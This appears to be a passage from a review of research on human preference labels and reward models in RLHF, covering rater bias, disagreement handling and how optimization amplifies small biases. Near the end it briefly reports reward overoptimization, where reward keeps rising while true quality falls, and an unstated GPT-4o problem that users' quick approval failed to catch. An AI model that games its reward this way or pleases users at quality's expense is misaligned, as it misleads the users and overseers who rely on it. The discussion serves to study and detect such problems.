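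Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response in each pair was more helpful or harmless. Where it found a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also matched that label, but on only 34% of those where neither did. This could mean that some human labels were mistakes, or that the language models shared a standard that differed from people's. Gehrmann gives a reason for caution about the first explanation: when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, they agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but neither matched more than 74% of the human labels.

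The audit's most useful tool for detecting guideline capture is a regression that estimates how much each feature of a response adds to its reward. GPT-4 Turbo marked responses for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. In the reward model trained without Anthropic's data, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a comparable harmful one, but in the later model it scored 2.09 points higher. The value of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. A company could add "refers the user to a professional" to the list and estimate its effect on both the reward and users' choices. If referrals greatly increased the reward but had no effect on users' choices, that would suggest the guideline on referrals was responsible.

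Features often occur together, so a regression can attribute an effect to the wrong one. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. It was more likely to switch to the rejected response if the rewriting made the chosen response less positive or the rejected one more positive, so its scores depended partly on tone.

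In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how raters and models handle conflicts between principles. They had GPT-4o judge which response in a pair better followed each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

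When at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, raters chose the other response in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs. In the PKU data, the figure ranged from 14% to 20%, depending on whether raters were judging safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. The word is unfair to Anthropic's workers, who had never seen these principles and largely used their own intuitions. GPT-4o may also have judged some pairs wrongly. The method would test a company's own raters better if it used the guidelines they had read.

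Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of response pairs. Buyl and colleagues used these conflicts to rank the principles by how often each one won, then calculated the percentage of principle pairs whose order differed between people and models. A score of 0% means the two rankings are identical, and a random ranking would average 50%.

| Model compared with human raters | Anthropic data | PKU data |
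|---|---|---|
| Reward models the researchers trained on the data | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the data | 28% | 36% |
| Language models before training with those rewards | 69% and 39% | 51% and 42% |
| Language models after training with those rewards | 71% and 44% | 52% and 48% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them moved no closer to those priorities. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a language model. Their measurement doesn't quite show that, because they asked each language model which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write responses. A model could write more like the raters' favorites without becoming a better judge of other people's text. One of the two language models, Llama-3 8B, contradicted the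 agreed principles in 66% of Anthropic's pairs even before this training, so it may have been a poor judge to begin with. A better test would have people compare the responses each model wrote before and after training.

### How the choice of raters changes a language model

Some companies skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The raters' standards then directly shape its responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using the same number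 of ratings from each group they compared.

Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced responses about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored almost 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Adjusting every group to the same average severity might therefore have removed something the models were learning.

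However, GPT-4o-mini did the final scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may have matched some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might have scored higher if Black participants had judged its responses.

The method of handling disagreement made a larger difference than who the raters were. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

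| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information. Some of the effect may come from the amount of data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses and requiring full agreement discarded most of them. But averaging, which leaves one rating per response just as majority voting does, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A company that needs a single label should therefore try an average before a majority vote. However, the study measured toxicity, and a less toxic model is not necessarily closer to what its raters wanted.

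### What optimization does to a small bias

During reinforcement learning, the language model shifts towards whatever earns a high reward, so a bias too small to notice in the labels can become obvious in its responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace this with a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model generates response y, r(y) is the reward for y, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a bias adds Δr to one response's reward relative to another's, it multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by e^(Δr/λ).

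Suppose a shared bias raises the share of raters who choose the page about lawyers from 50% to 53%. This gives the page a reward lead of 0.12. If the starting model was equally likely to write the page or the letter, ideal training would make it write the page 53% of the time with λ = 1, 77% with λ = 0.1 and 92% with λ = 0.05. Real training usually stops before this optimum, so a company has to measure the actual effect. It would also need more than a thousand labels on pairs like this one to measure the original preference to within three percentage points.

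In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, the reward kept rising during training after the score from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality, had begun to fall. Held-out accuracy does little to reveal such problems. Raj cites a study of personalized preferences in which reward models' accuracy rankings correlated at only 0.08 to 0.31 with the rankings of the language models they guided.

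A company can check its reward model by saving copies of the language model at several stages of training and having users compare each copy's responses with the starting model's. If the reward keeps rising while users' preference for the new responses falls, the company should stop at an earlier stage. The comparison should include considered judgments as well as quick ratings, since users' immediate approval did not reveal the problem with GPT-4o in 2025.

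### Does correcting for rater effects help?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train one reward model on raw labels and another on labels corrected for severity or drift, then test both on users' choices. Raj's correction for how each rater uses the scale comes closest, but it adjusts the rewards after training and doesn't change which response ranks first.

The correction lowered the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, but nearly all of that gain came from a minority of raters with unusual baselines. Predictions improved for about 72% of raters and worsened for 28%. The method pulls raters with few ratings towards the average, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter.

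Raj then trained a language model with corrected and uncorrected rewards. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. In the formula above, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because Z absorbs it, but halving every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. If the correction shrinks rewards, it may therefore help just by strengthening the penalty, which is a simpler explanation than better measurement of raters. An uncorrected run with a stronger penalty would test this.

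In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on people left out of training rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the correction almost never changes which of two responses ranks higher for a given rater, so relabeling with uncorrected rewards should usually produce the same winners. The gain may come from replacing inconsistent human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. The gain is evidence of validity only if the test labels are people's original choices.

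*Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrains a reward model to remove its reliance on surface cues, rather than to correct for rater effects. The method estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's performance on a benchmark, then chooses new weights and retrains the model. A company could use its users' choices as the benchmark, provided it held some of them out for the final test.

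The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A company would need scores with rater identifiers, and pairs in which different people scored the two responses. It would train one reward model on the raw pairs and another on pairs rebuilt from severity-adjusted scores, using the same prompts and the same amount of data. Both models would predict new choices by trained raters and by users. The correction should help most where severity varied with the source of the response. If it improves agreement with raters but not with users, the remaining problem may lie in the company's guidelines.
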